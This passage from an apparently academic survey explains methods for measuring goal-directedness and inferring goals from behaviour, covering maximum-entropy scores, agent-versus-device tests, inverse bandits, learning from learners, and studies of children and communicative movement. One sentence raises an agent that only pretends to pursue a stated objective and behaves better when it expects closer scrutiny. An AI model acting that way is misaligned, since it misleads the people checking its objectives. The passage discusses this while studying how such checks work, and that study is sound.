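The observer first draws a causal model, a diagram of the relevant variables and the direct effects between them, with probabilities attached. In the mouse's case, the cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. The cheese's position affects which way the mouse goes, and the position and the move together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. The observer marks the move as a decision and adds a hypothetical utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

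The next step is to predict what a mouse with that utility would do. Predicting perfect behavior would underrate a clumsy mouse that also wants cheese, so MacDermott and colleagues use a family of predictions, one for each level of success. Each prediction is the highest-entropy policy, meaning the most random one, that achieves that average utility. For example, a mouse could get the cheese 80% of the time by always succeeding when the cheese is on the right and succeeding 60% of the time when it is on the left. The most random policy succeeds 80% of the time on both sides, and using it assumes nothing about the mouse except how successful it is. These policies are the noisily rational ones, with negative β for mice that do worse than chance.

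The score is how much better the best policy in the family predicts the agent's actions than a uniform guess does:

score = max over β of the average of [ln π_β(a) − ln(1/n)].

Here a is the action the agent takes, π_β(a) is its probability under the policy, and n is the number of available actions. If the agent makes several decisions, the observer adds up the terms. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat.

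For the mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is ln 2. The average log-probability of its choices is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50, compared with ln ½, or −0.69, for a uniform guess. The difference is 0.19 nats per choice. Over ten choices this adds up to 1.93 nats, and exp(1.93) gives the earlier likelihood ratio of about 6.9. A mouse that never misses is perfectly predictable, so it scores 0.69 nats per choice, the maximum for a choice between two arms.

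| Success rate | Best β | Score per choice | Likelihood ratio after ten choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 | 6.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 | 6.9 |
| 100% | ∞ | 0.69 | 1,024 |

A low score on a short record may be due to luck. A mouse that chooses by coin flip succeeds in exactly five runs out of ten only about a quarter of the time, so it will usually score a little above zero.

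### What the score responds to

The units of the utility function don't affect the score, because the observer lets β vary and doubling the utilities halves the best β. If the observer instead fixed β at 1, the average log-probability for a mouse that never misses would be −0.13 with utilities of ±1 and −0.018 with utilities of ±2. The same mouse would then seem to want cheese more because the observer chose larger utilities.

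Some other scores lack this property. *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* proposes several scores, including how often a system reaches a goal compared with random behavior and how quickly it does so. Another is the fraction of the best available value that the system gives up. A commenter objected that adding a constant to every value changes this fraction without changing what the system prefers. For example, if the best action is worth 10 and the system takes one worth 8, it gives up 20%, but adding 90 to both values reduces that to 2%.

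MacDermott and colleagues prove that their score is never negative and never more than the sum of ln n over all the decisions. It is zero for an agent that chooses uniformly at random and reaches the maximum if the agent follows the only optimal policy. Longer tasks can produce higher scores because they give the agent more decisions in which to show its goal. The score is also zero for any goal the agent cannot affect, because every policy then has the same average utility. The most random of these policies is the uniform one, so knowing the goal does not help predict the agent's behavior.

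As the first row of the table shows, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores as high as one that finds it 80% of the time. The scores match because they measure only whether the behavior looks accidental, and neither mouse's does. An observer therefore can't tell from the score alone whether an agent is pursuing a stated objective or avoiding it. MacDermott and colleagues point out a simple fix, which is to make the score negative when the agent does worse than chance.

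### When the goal is unknown

An observer with no particular goal in mind can compute the score for every utility function in some class and keep the highest score. The class might be all utility functions of a chosen variable. If the variable has two values, such as getting the cheese or not, the agent can only prefer getting the cheese, prefer not getting it, or be indifferent.

The score depends heavily on which variables the utility is allowed to depend on. If these include the agent's own actions, any agent that never acts at random gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues say that it would therefore not be very insightful to score a language model on the text it writes. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove more generally that any system acts optimally for some combination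 of goal and beliefs, though the combination may be trivial. They also prove that for any deterministic system, some combination picks out its behavior uniquely. A measure is therefore meaningful only if it restricts the goals it considers. MacDermott and colleagues do this by choosing variables that exclude the agent's actions.

They also prove that if an agent can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high on the earlier outcome as on the later one. The score therefore has trouble distinguishing means from ends. For example, a mouse that can get cheese only by being in the right square will score at least as high on being in that square as on getting the cheese. This helps an observer who can't wait for the final outcome, because the agent's pursuit of it will also show in the score for the earlier one. But a high score on a stated objective could also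 mean that the objective is only a step toward something else.

### Two small experiments

In longer tasks, the observer can find the best β by trial and error. They start with any value, compute the noisily rational policy for that value, and compare its average utility with the agent's. They raise β if the agent does better and lower it if the agent does worse. Repeating this always leads to the best value. The method requires running different policies in the environment, so a record of past behavior isn't enough.

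MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a 4-by-10 grid, where an agent has to walk from one top corner to the other without falling off a cliff along the top edge. A wind sometimes blows it one square closer to the edge. The agent's reward is 10 for the goal, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square. They scored agents against this reward function and also used a neural network to search for the reward function that gave the highest score.

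In one experiment they enlarged the goal from one square to four, each time scoring an agent that behaved optimally.

| Goal squares | Score on the actual reward | Score on the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best reward found stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares. A reward for those squares alone predicted its path better than its actual reward did, so an agent that perfectly pursues an easy stated objective can look as if it has a narrower one. In the first row, the actual reward scored higher than any reward the network found, which means the search can miss the best answer.

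In the other experiment, the agents took a random action some fraction of the time. At 10%, the score was 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best reward found. By 90%, both were close to zero. The gap at 10% probably comes from the kind of mistake these agents make. A noisily rational agent rarely makes a disastrous mistake, but an agent that acts at random one time in ten does so as often next to the cliff as anywhere else. So a low score may mean that the observer has the wrong model of the agent's errors, which is the planner problem again.

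### Goals against reflexes

Predictions based on a goal can easily be more accurate than a uniform guess, even for a mouse that mechanically turns toward the strongest smell. An observer may therefore want to know whether the goal explains the behavior better than the reflex does. Orseau and colleagues make this comparison for a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons.

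Under the device hypothesis, each of the triangle's moves depends on what is in front of it and which way it last moved. With 24 such situations and four moves, there are about 280 trillion deterministic rules, and Orseau and colleagues average over all of them and over random rules too. Under the agent hypothesis, the triangle heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with an unknown error rate. They give the two hypotheses equal prior probability.

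| Path | Better explanation | How many times more probable |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | over 200 million |
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | about 940 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | about 98,000 |
| 100 random moves | Device | about 12 |

The third path shows that an agent can be inefficient and still clearly pursue a goal. The last row is misleading, because a uniform guess would predict the random moves about 20 times better than the device hypothesis does. Orseau and colleagues assume that every path comes from either a device or an agent, so their method picks the better of those two explanations even when both are poor. The maximum entropy score for the random moves would correctly be near zero.

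In another run, the triangle goes toward one balloon and then turns toward a different one. If agents have to keep the same goal throughout, the odds favor the device hypothesis by about a trillion to one. If they can occasionally change goals, the odds favor the agent hypothesis by about 700 trillion to one. An observer who assumes that goals never change can therefore mistake an agent for a device with extreme confidence.

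### Changing the world and watching for a response

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe can stop the water, but nobody would say that it is trying to. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, argue that Orseau and colleagues' method could mistake such a rock for an agent, because it is based only on what a system actually does. They propose that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock doesn't meet this definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, whereas a firm that wants to make money would change its prices if its customers became more sensitive to them.

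Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse standing on ice between two squares. The mouse moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, choosing right succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that wants cheese should start choosing left. It should also switch to left if the cheese stays where it was and the ice instead becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. The mouse has to know about the change, so the experimenter repeats the new arrangement until the mouse has had time to learn it.

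This method can separate means from ends. Suppose the experimenter arranges for the cheese to arrive wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the slipperiness of the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. If it keeps adjusting, it wants to be in that square. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure built from such tests finds every decision and every goal in a system if the experimenter can alter every relevant cause and effect and the agents always respond optimally. Real animals and governments don't meet these conditions, but the logic of each test doesn't depend on running all the others.

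Whether something counts as an agent also depends on what one includes in the system. A thermostat is not an agent by itself, because if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Likewise, an AI system that can no longer adapt after training is an agent only when considered together with its training process.

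MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, consider their measure an improvement on its procedure because it gives a degree rather than a yes or no, and because they can compute it in practice. They also show that the earlier procedure finds an agent in one diagram of the mouse's situation but not in another that describes the same facts. However, their score describes behavior only in the conditions where the observer measured it, and two almost identical agents can get very different scores if an early difference takes them to different places. They suggest combining the approaches by recomputing the score after each change to the world, but leave this to future work.

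### Measures based on complexity

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, proposed a definition under which a goal-directed agent must have done something difficult. Let C(π) be the complexity of a policy, which counts the length of the program that produces it and also the time and memory it uses. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is a utility function U and a set of beliefs such that every policy π′ that does as well or better, judged by that utility and those beliefs, satisfies

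C(π′) ≥ C(U) + complexity of the beliefs + g.

The measure g is large when a goal is simple to state but no simple policy achieves it as well as the agent does. Winning at Go is a plausible example, since the rules are short but strong play takes a lot of computation. If the goal is defined as doing whatever the agent does, g is near zero, because that reward function is about as complex as the policy itself.

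The measure counts time and memory as well as program length because "take the best action for U" is a very short program. If only length counted, a policy could never be much more complex than its goal. Orseau and colleagues face the same difficulty when they extend their method to all possible programs, because a short interpreter can turn any agent into a device. They suggest penalizing devices for computing time. But their scheme does not penalize agents for planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals. Kosoy later found that length alone can work if the agent's beliefs cover every computable world, because no program can then behave perfectly.

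An agent can really pursue a goal and still score low on Kosoy's definition. A mouse that always walks to cheese it can smell gets the maximum entropy score, but its g is close to zero, because "walk toward the cheese" is no more complex than "get the cheese". Calculating g also requires the agent's complete policy, and Kosoy left open how hard the calculation would be. Kosoy conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined goals, which would soften Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Kosoy later came to think that the formal version of this conjecture was false, but that another version might work.

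### Is there an objective measure?

One of Rajcic and Søgaard's technical objections to objective measurement uses a maze without cheese. They conclude from it that MacDermott and colleagues' definition makes any agent goal-directed toward things it cannot affect. But the maximum entropy score in that maze is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote, and reply that a score of zero doesn't show that the mouse has no goal. MacDermott and colleagues agree, and describe their score as a measure of evidence. A score of zero corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1, so the observer should keep their prior opinion and would need to test the mouse in a maze with cheese to learn more.

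The same answer applies to two other cases from Rajcic and Søgaard: a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, and a mouse that collects black holes and gets pulled into one whichever way it goes. Tom Everitt and colleagues handle cases like the stone by first estimating what the agent is capable of. Rajcic and Søgaard say the verdict on the mouse depends on how one formalizes "affecting" the outcome. The score is zero either way, because all policies have equal utility.

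Their objection about the granularity of goals is harder to answer. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin or to win in under an hour. A mouse may want cheese only together with olives, and it is unclear whether owning the legal rights to some cheese would count as obtaining it. An observer can score each description of the goal on the same behavior and see which predicts it best, as happened with the nearest squares on the cliff. One can always add another condition to a description, but someone checking a stated objective needs to test only the differences that matter to them. For example, if the stated objective is to find mozzarella and the type of cheese matters, they can test whether the mouse also pursues cheddar.

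Rajcic and Søgaard then put two mice in the maze, each choosing at the same moment and each watching what the other chooses. The causal diagram now contains a loop, so the standard method for calculating probabilities from it no longer works. Dividing time into small steps removes the loop, because each mouse then reacts to what the other did a moment ago. The mice must still reason strategically. If one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory can handle this by looking for policies that are best responses to each other, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions, and the usual methods assume that both mice know the rules and each other's aims.

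The problem is easier if the second mouse's behavior is known and stable, because the observer can treat it as part of the first mouse's environment and compute the score as usual. Kenton and colleagues' method allows two agents' decision rules to depend on each other. In their reinforcement learning example, one component rates actions and another chooses the highest-rated one, and the method correctly finds two agents with different goals. Neither approach helps much with a bluffing mouse that also adapts to the observer.

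Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the agent does not settle the matter either. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that goals leave no readable trace, because the classifiers may be at fault, as Rajcic and Søgaard accept. Arghal and colleagues had more success reading a model's activity while it worked on a task.

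On one view, any score of goal-directedness describes the fit between a system and somebody's model of it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues defend a similar view in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They argue that whether something is an agent depends on where one draws its boundary, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and what counts as adapting. For example, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has a goal if one counts "set it to 20 degrees" as a goal. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system, and proposes looking at how the system processes information instead.

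The measures depend on the choice of variables, utility function and trials, but anyone who makes the same choices will get 0.19 for the mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if people state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. However, someone who has already seen the behavior can choose assumptions to suit a conclusion. In the cliff example with four goal squares, a critic could report that the agent scores only 18.9 on its stated objective and 35.4 on a narrower one, although it was pursuing the stated objective perfectly. Agreeing on the variables and the rival goals before the trials begin makes this harder.

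## Agents that are still exploring or learning

An agent that is still learning which options are good tries many that it will later drop. An observer who assumes that the agent already knows will mistake these early choices for preferences.

Suppose a slot machine has two arms. The left arm pays a prize on 40% of pulls and the right arm on 60%. A gambler who doesn't know this plans to pull each arm five times, then stay with whichever paid more often, tossing a coin if they tie. An observer sees the pulls but not the prizes. The observer knows one arm pays on 40% of pulls and the other on 60%, but wrongly assumes the gambler knows which is which and picks the better one 90% of the time.

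Each pull of the left arm then multiplies the observer's odds that the left arm is better by 0.9/0.1, or 9. After five pulls, the observer gives odds of 59,049 to 1 in favor of the left arm, which is the worse one. The next five pulls, all of the right arm, bring the odds back to even. If the gambler then stays with the right arm, ten more pulls make the odds about 3.5 billion to 1 in its favor.

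An observer who knew the plan would learn nothing from the first ten pulls, because the gambler would have made them whatever the prizes were. The eleventh pull shows which arm did better in the trial. This plan finds the better arm about 73% of the time, so the odds in favor of the right arm should be only about 2.75 to 1. Later pulls add no information, because the gambler has already decided. The observer who assumed the gambler was an expert reaches the right answer but is far too confident in it.

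### Inverse bandits

Researchers call this kind of learning problem a multi-armed bandit. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) define the inverse bandit problem as inferring each arm's payout rate from a learner's pulls alone. They simulated learners on a machine with four arms and showed an observer five pulls. The table gives the logarithm of the probability density that the observer then assigned to the true payout rates. An observer who ignored the pulls would score 0.

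| Learner's strategy | Observer knows the strategy | Observer assumes expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Usually pull the arm with the best average so far | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Stay after a win, switch after a loss | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Pull each arm with the probability that it is the best (Thompson sampling) | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Favor uncertain arms, with some noise | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index, the best strategy when later prizes count for less | 0.94 | 0.20 |

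For three of the five strategies, an observer who assumed the learner was an expert would have done better to ignore its pulls. The learner that switches arms after every loss was the easiest to understand. It never settles on the best arm, but each choice shows whether the previous pull won.

Chan and colleagues also simulated a robot that could override the learner's choices. When the robot assumed the learner was already an expert, four of the five learners did worse than they would have alone. Assuming the wrong learning strategy was usually less harmful, but it could also leave the learner worse off. So an observer needs a fair idea of how an agent is learning, as well as knowing that it is.

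### What the decline of exploration reveals

A learner can reject a terrible arm quickly but needs many pulls to tell two similar arms apart, so the time it takes to give up on an arm is evidence of how bad the arm is. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a method for learners that use either of two common strategies.

In successive elimination, the learner pulls all the remaining arms in turn and keeps an average for each. It drops an arm when its average falls below the best one by twice a margin of error. If the learner plans T pulls in total, the margin after n pulls of each arm is √(2 ln T / n). The difference between the averages has only just reached twice the margin when the learner drops the arm, so the observer can estimate

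gap ≈ 2√(2 ln T / n).

With T = 10,000, an arm that the learner drops after 200 pulls yields about 0.61 less reward per pull than the best arm, and one that it drops after 800 pulls yields about 0.30 less.

The other strategy, upper confidence bound, always pulls the arm whose average plus margin is highest. An arm's margin shrinks as the learner pulls it, so the learner occasionally returns to neglected arms. The observer looks for the last time the learner tried a worse arm before going back to its favorite. The two arms' sums are nearly equal at that point, so the gap between their averages is about the difference between their margins, which the observer can calculate from the number of times the learner has pulled each arm.

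Guo and colleagues prove that for both strategies, if the learner runs for long enough, the expected error for an arm is at most a constant times √(ln(n√K)/n), where K is the number of arms and n is the expected number of times the learner pulls that arm. They also prove that no method can improve on an error of order 1/√n, whatever the learner's strategy. Someone who saw every prize and averaged them would also have an error of about that size, so an observer loses little by seeing only the choices.

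However, a good learner rarely pulls bad arms, which makes those arms hard to estimate. In simulations with two arms, the observer's squared error was roughly inversely proportional to the learner's total loss from pulling the worse one. Guo and colleagues also ran a search for the charging method that makes a battery last longest, using lifetimes based on real experiments and physical simulations. The observer's estimates for 20 charging methods improved as the search went on. In all these tests, the learner was an algorithm whose settings the observer knew. An observer who doesn't know the exact margins can still learn how the arms' shortfalls compare, for example that one arm falls short by twice as much as another.

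The method fails for the gambler who tries each arm five times, because the length of that trial doesn't depend on the prizes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can learn without knowing the learner's strategy. They assume only that the learner's average loss, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero over time. They prove that the observer can then learn which action is best but, in general, nothing about how much better it is. For example, if a learner only ever pulls the left arm, the right arm might pay nothing or just as much as the left. Knowing the best action may still be enough to test a stated objective against a rival, if the rival objective has a different best action.

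An observer can also infer how much more a learner values one arm than another if the learner's reward estimates become accurate over time and it is noisily rational, meaning that it chooses each arm with probability proportional to exp(β × estimated reward). With β = 1, a learner that ends up choosing the right arm 73% of the time and the left arm 27% must value the right arm about 1 unit more, since ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. The inference is possible because such a learner never stops choosing the worse arm sometimes, and how often it does so depends on the difference in value.

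### Inferring what a learner believes

A gambler who wants to win may avoid the better arm after bad luck with it. The gambler is still pursuing the stated objective, so an observer judging sincerity needs to know what the gambler believes about the arms. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, estimate these beliefs for learners that choose at random, with probabilities that depend on each arm's estimated payout and on how uncertain that estimate is. The observer can calculate the uncertainty from the number of pulls, the learner's starting assumptions and how much the prizes vary. With the uncertainty and the choice probabilities, the observer can then infer how much the learner thinks the arms' payouts differ.

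In one version of the model, a learner with an uncertainty of 0.2 about each of two arms picks its favorite 70% of the time if it believes the gap between them is 0.21, 99% of the time if it believes the gap is 0.93, and 99.9% if 1.24. Telling the last two cases apart takes hundreds of choices, during which the learner's beliefs may change, so Petriconi and colleagues use only the periods when the learner is still choosing both arms fairly often. To measure the choice probabilities in their main simulations, they had the learner update its beliefs only once every 500 pulls or more, which few real learners would do.

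### Learning from a learner

With agents that move through an environment, the observer can use the way the policy changes. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, assume that the learner improves its policy in steps. At each step, it works out the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s and then carrying on with its old policy π₁. It then adopts a new policy π₂ with

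π₂(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/α),

where α sets how much randomness it keeps.

Suppose a learner starts by moving at random in the four-cell corridor, with γ = 0.9 and α = 1. If it gets a reward of 1 for each step that ends in the last cell, then after one improvement it goes right with probability 0.58, 0.75, 0.89 and 0.79 in the four cells. If it instead gets a reward of 1 for each move to the right, the probability is 0.73 in every cell. A perfectly rational expert would go right everywhere in both cases, so a single step of learning can distinguish rewards that the expert's behavior can't.

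To recover the reward, the observer takes the logarithm of π₂, which gives Q up to a constant in each state, and then uses π₁ to subtract the part of Q that comes from later steps. Jacq and colleagues prove that two successive policies are enough to find the reward function, apart from changes that don't affect which policy is best. But the observer has to know both policies exactly, as well as how actions change the state, the discount factor, α and the learning rule.

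Jacq and colleagues tested how much of this matters on a small grid by training an observer on the reward it had inferred. The observer saw 1,000 moves from each stage of learning and assumed α = 0.7 when the true value was 0.3. It outscored three of four kinds of learner, including one that improved in random steps, and did slightly worse than the fourth. The observer also outperformed the learner on three of four simulated robot tasks. On the fourth, a hopping robot, it ended up worse than the learner had been at the start. The observer may have mistaken the learner's lack of ability for a goal. Jacq and colleagues suggest that the robot fell so often in early training that the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding.

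Real learners also get worse at times. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume only that the learner adjusts its policy in the direction that would raise its reward fastest, even if it sometimes overshoots. The observer looks for the reward function whose predicted adjustments best match the actual ones. On a grid, this method recovered the rewards of four kinds of learner, only one of which followed the assumed rule. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed for the learner that followed the rule and needed more steps for two of the others. Ramponi and colleagues' method also succeeded with the hopping robot, but they restricted the possible rewards to combinations of distance moved and effort, which makes the problem much easier.

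### Children at play

Children often make tasks harder than necessary, even when they have nothing obvious to learn from doing so. Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, first showed 24 children, mostly preschoolers, pairs of characters doing the same task and asked which one was playing. In one story, a character ran straight to a box while another hopped around in a spiral. Fourteen children picked the inefficient character in all three stories, and nine did so in two. The inefficient actions were also more eye-catching, so this is weak evidence that the children were judging efficiency.

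The other experiments tested what children do themselves. In one, 38 four- and five-year-olds had to fetch a pencil in one task and a box of stickers in another. Some pencils were in a cup within easy reach and others were high on a wall. The stickers lay at the center of a spiral path marked on the carpet. Each child did one task after a request for help and the other after a suggestion to play a game.

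In some of the search experiments, children looked for a ball that was either in a single drawer or in one of twelve. In others, they looked for a button that played music, which was either on a toy with two buttons or on one with eight. The practical version gave them a reason to find the target, such as rolling the ball down a ramp, while the play version was a game of hide-and-seek. The table shows how many children chose the option that took more effort, such as taking the spiral path or starting with the twelve drawers.

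| Experiment | Children | Costly choice with a practical goal | Costly choice in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching, ages 4–5 | 38 | 18% | 66% |
| Searching, ages 4–5 | 40 | 23% | 60% |
| Searching again, ages 4–5 | 40 | 25% | 75% |
| Searching again, age 3 | 29 | 59% | 76% |

When asked, most of the older children who chose the larger search in play said that the smaller one would be easier. The three-year-olds' choices did not differ significantly between the two conditions, and only 12 of the 29 could say which search was easier. They may not have understood the difference or may have treated everything as play.

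The children's extra effort followed a pattern. All 13 who went for a pencil on the wall during play reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who took a roundabout way to the stickers kept to the spiral. Chu and Schulz conclude that children at play invent a constraint and then act efficiently within it. However, the instructions mentioned playing or a game, so the children may have been doing what they thought those words required.

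### Signs of exploration

These results suggest checking whether an agent makes fewer odd choices as it gains experience, as an explorer should. But the learner that switches after every loss never settles on one option, and a learner in a changing world has good reason to start exploring again. An agent can also stop exploring too soon. A gambler who always pulls the arm with the best average so far may abandon the better arm forever after one unlucky pull, so even a settled choice may not reflect what the gambler would prefer with more experience.

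An explorer should also favor options it knows little about and lose interest once it has the answer. Chu and Schulz cite an experiment by Perez and Feigenson in which infants stopped investigating a ball that had seemed to pass through a solid wall once they saw a hole in the wall. An observer can run a similar test by showing a gambler how well the neglected arm pays. The test misses learners that explore on a fixed schedule or at random, because their exploration doesn't depend on what they know.

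Finally, an agent that is exploring should experiment less when the current choice matters more than later ones. Suppose a gambler knows that the left arm pays 60% of the time and has never tried the right arm, whose payout rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. With four pulls left, trying the right arm first gives an expected 2.43 prizes and staying on the left gives 2.40. With three left, staying is better, by 1.80 to 1.78. Doubling every prize wouldn't change which choice is better, but with four pulls left, doubling only the next prize makes staying better, by 3.00 to 2.93. A change of behavior under higher stakes isn't proof of exploration, though, since an agent only pretending to pursue the objective might also behave better when it expects closer scrutiny.

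Play can fail the first two checks. The children already knew where the stickers were, so more information would not have shortened their route, and some went around the spiral again after completing it. Giving the task a practical purpose made most of the older children efficient, though 7 of 19 still reached for a pencil on the wall when the experimenter needed one. An observer may be able to recognize play from how carefully the agent follows an unnecessary rule, as the children did on the spiral. But the observer has to guess the rule. A child who had privately decided to open every other drawer would seem to be searching haphazardly.

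## Experiments on how people tell a goal from a display

When people judge what others are trying to do, they start by expecting efficient action. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) summarizes experiments by György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues on infants between six and twelve months old. The infants watched shapes move around a screen and expected them to take the most efficient path to a target, even after the surroundings changed. For example, if a shape had gone around an obstacle to reach something, they expected it to go straight once the obstacle was gone. Given any two of the goal, the surroundings and the movement, the infants could work out the third. Liu and Spelke (2016) report that by the age of five, children assume people plan their actions to gain as much as they can while giving up as little as they can.

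### Inverse planning

Baker and colleagues propose that people infer goals by inverse planning, which is much like inverse reinforcement learning with a noisily rational agent. To test this, they showed 16 people 99 animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three places marked A, B and C. The dot represented an alien heading for one of them. Each animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

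A wall stood in the alien's way, and in some mazes the wall had a gap. When there was no gap, people who saw the alien go around the wall thought A and B were about equally likely to be its goal. When there was a gap, they thought B was less likely, because an alien going to B would have gone through the gap. They were comparing the alien's route with routes it could have taken.

A model in which the alien occasionally changes its goal had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.82 for a model with one fixed goal. But a simple rule of thumb, that the goal is whatever the last move was toward, reached 0.96. The evidence that people consider the whole path therefore rests on a few trials in which the last move pointed equally toward A and B. In those trials, if the alien had ignored the gap earlier, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule of thumb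 predicted about equal ratings.

None of these models includes display, so they can explain an unexpected turn only as a mistake, a change of mind or a stop on the way to somewhere else.

### Movements meant to be noticed

In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* (2022), Royka, Chen and colleagues ran seven studies of how people recognize that a movement is meant to communicate. They suspected that observers look for movements that no one would make for a practical purpose.

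In the first study, 30 people watched a dot trace 23 different paths. The dot represented an anthropologist on an island, who was either doing tasks or signaling to a helicopter overhead. Royka and colleagues measured how unusual each path was as

1 − (shortest distance from start to end) / (distance walked).

Someone who walks 40 meters and ends up 10 meters from the start scores 0.75, and someone who returns to the start scores 1. The higher a path's score, the more people thought the anthropologist was communicating. The correlation was 0.80, and it was 0.87 when Royka and colleagues repeated the study with 30 other people. In the second study, the average rating rose by about 1.4 points on a 7-point scale each time the anthropologist retraced a path, although the total distance was the same in every video.

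The third study used some of the same paths but put lakes on both sides, which gave the anthropologist a practical reason to take a winding route. The average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99, so people were not just reacting to the shape of the path.

Royka and colleagues tested whether people called the strange paths communicative only because they could think of no other explanation. They showed the paths to another group without mentioning communication, and asked them to explain each one and rate how hard this was. The difficulty ratings had almost no correlation with the paths' scores (0.10). In a repeat, the correlation was 0.38, so the strange paths may have been somewhat harder to explain, though a fuller analysis found no significant effect.

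Royka and colleagues also built a model that treats some inefficient paths, such as zigzagging toward an object, as normal. For each place the walker might be going, the model multiplies the probability that someone going there would follow this path by the prior probability of that destination, then adds up the results. The lower the total, the more communicative the path should look. For example, suppose there are ten equally likely destinations, and a path would be taken by half the people going to one of them and nobody going to the others. That path scores 0.05. Pacing back and forth scores close to zero because it suits no destination. The model's correlation with people's ratings was 0.77. It made its largest errors on paths that retraced themselves, which people found more communicative than it predicted, and on paths that wandered slowly in one direction, which they found less communicative.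 People seem to consider how soon a movement stops making practical sense, as well as whether it does.

The last four studies used videos of a woman who stopped stirring a bowl to make a hand movement. In the basic version, she did something practical, such as wiping her hands or moving her hair. In other versions, she made a similar movement in a place where it could achieve nothing, repeated the basic movement three times, or did both. The videos did not show her eyes. Both changes made people more confident that she was communicating. How weird or familiar a movement looked did not explain this effect.

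Royka and colleagues repeated some of this work with the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, and with residents of San Borja, the nearest town.

| Judgment | US | San Borja | Tsimane' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced movement is the message, not the basic one | 84% | 61% | 56–58% |
| Repeated movement is the message, not the basic one | 91% | 76% | 61–63% |
| Someone else is in the room (displaced and repeated) | 95% | – | 79% |
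| Explanation involves communication (displaced and repeated) | 81% | – | 62% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two rows. The last row counts only explanations that were clearly either practical or communicative. The Tsimane' results are in the same direction as the American ones but are much weaker in the first two rows. Royka and colleagues warn that the groups may have understood the task differently. They also excluded 58 Tsimane' participants from the first comparison, leaving 180, so the evidence that these judgments are universal is only suggestive.

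In most of the studies, Royka and colleagues told participants that about half of the videos would involve communication or a second person. The participants had to sort messages from practical actions, which is easier than noticing a message when nobody has mentioned one. Their open-ended explanations are better evidence that people recognize messages spontaneously, although one of the two practice videos showed someone pointing.

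The studies also treated practical and communicative goals as alternatives, but an action can serve both. Someone may hammer in a nail partly to show a child how to do it. Royka and colleagues mention people who scratch an eye with the middle finger as a rude gesture, which lets them deny that they meant anything by it. The lakes gave the anthropologist a similar excuse. A practical excuse makes people less likely to see a message in an action, whether or not there is one.

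### When the movement itself seems to be the goal

An observer who can find neither a practical purpose nor a message may conclude that the agent just wants to make the movement. In *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, Schachner and Carey (2013) showed people a cartoon character, Tim, who repeatedly jumped, slid left, jumped, and slid right. Some viewers saw Tim sort colored balls into boxes this way, while others saw him make the same movements in an empty space. All 26 people who saw the balls said Tim meant to sort them. Of the 102 who saw no balls, 50 said the movements were the goal, while 33 invented an outside goal, such as looking for something. Those who thought the movements were the goal expected Tim to continue the pattern.

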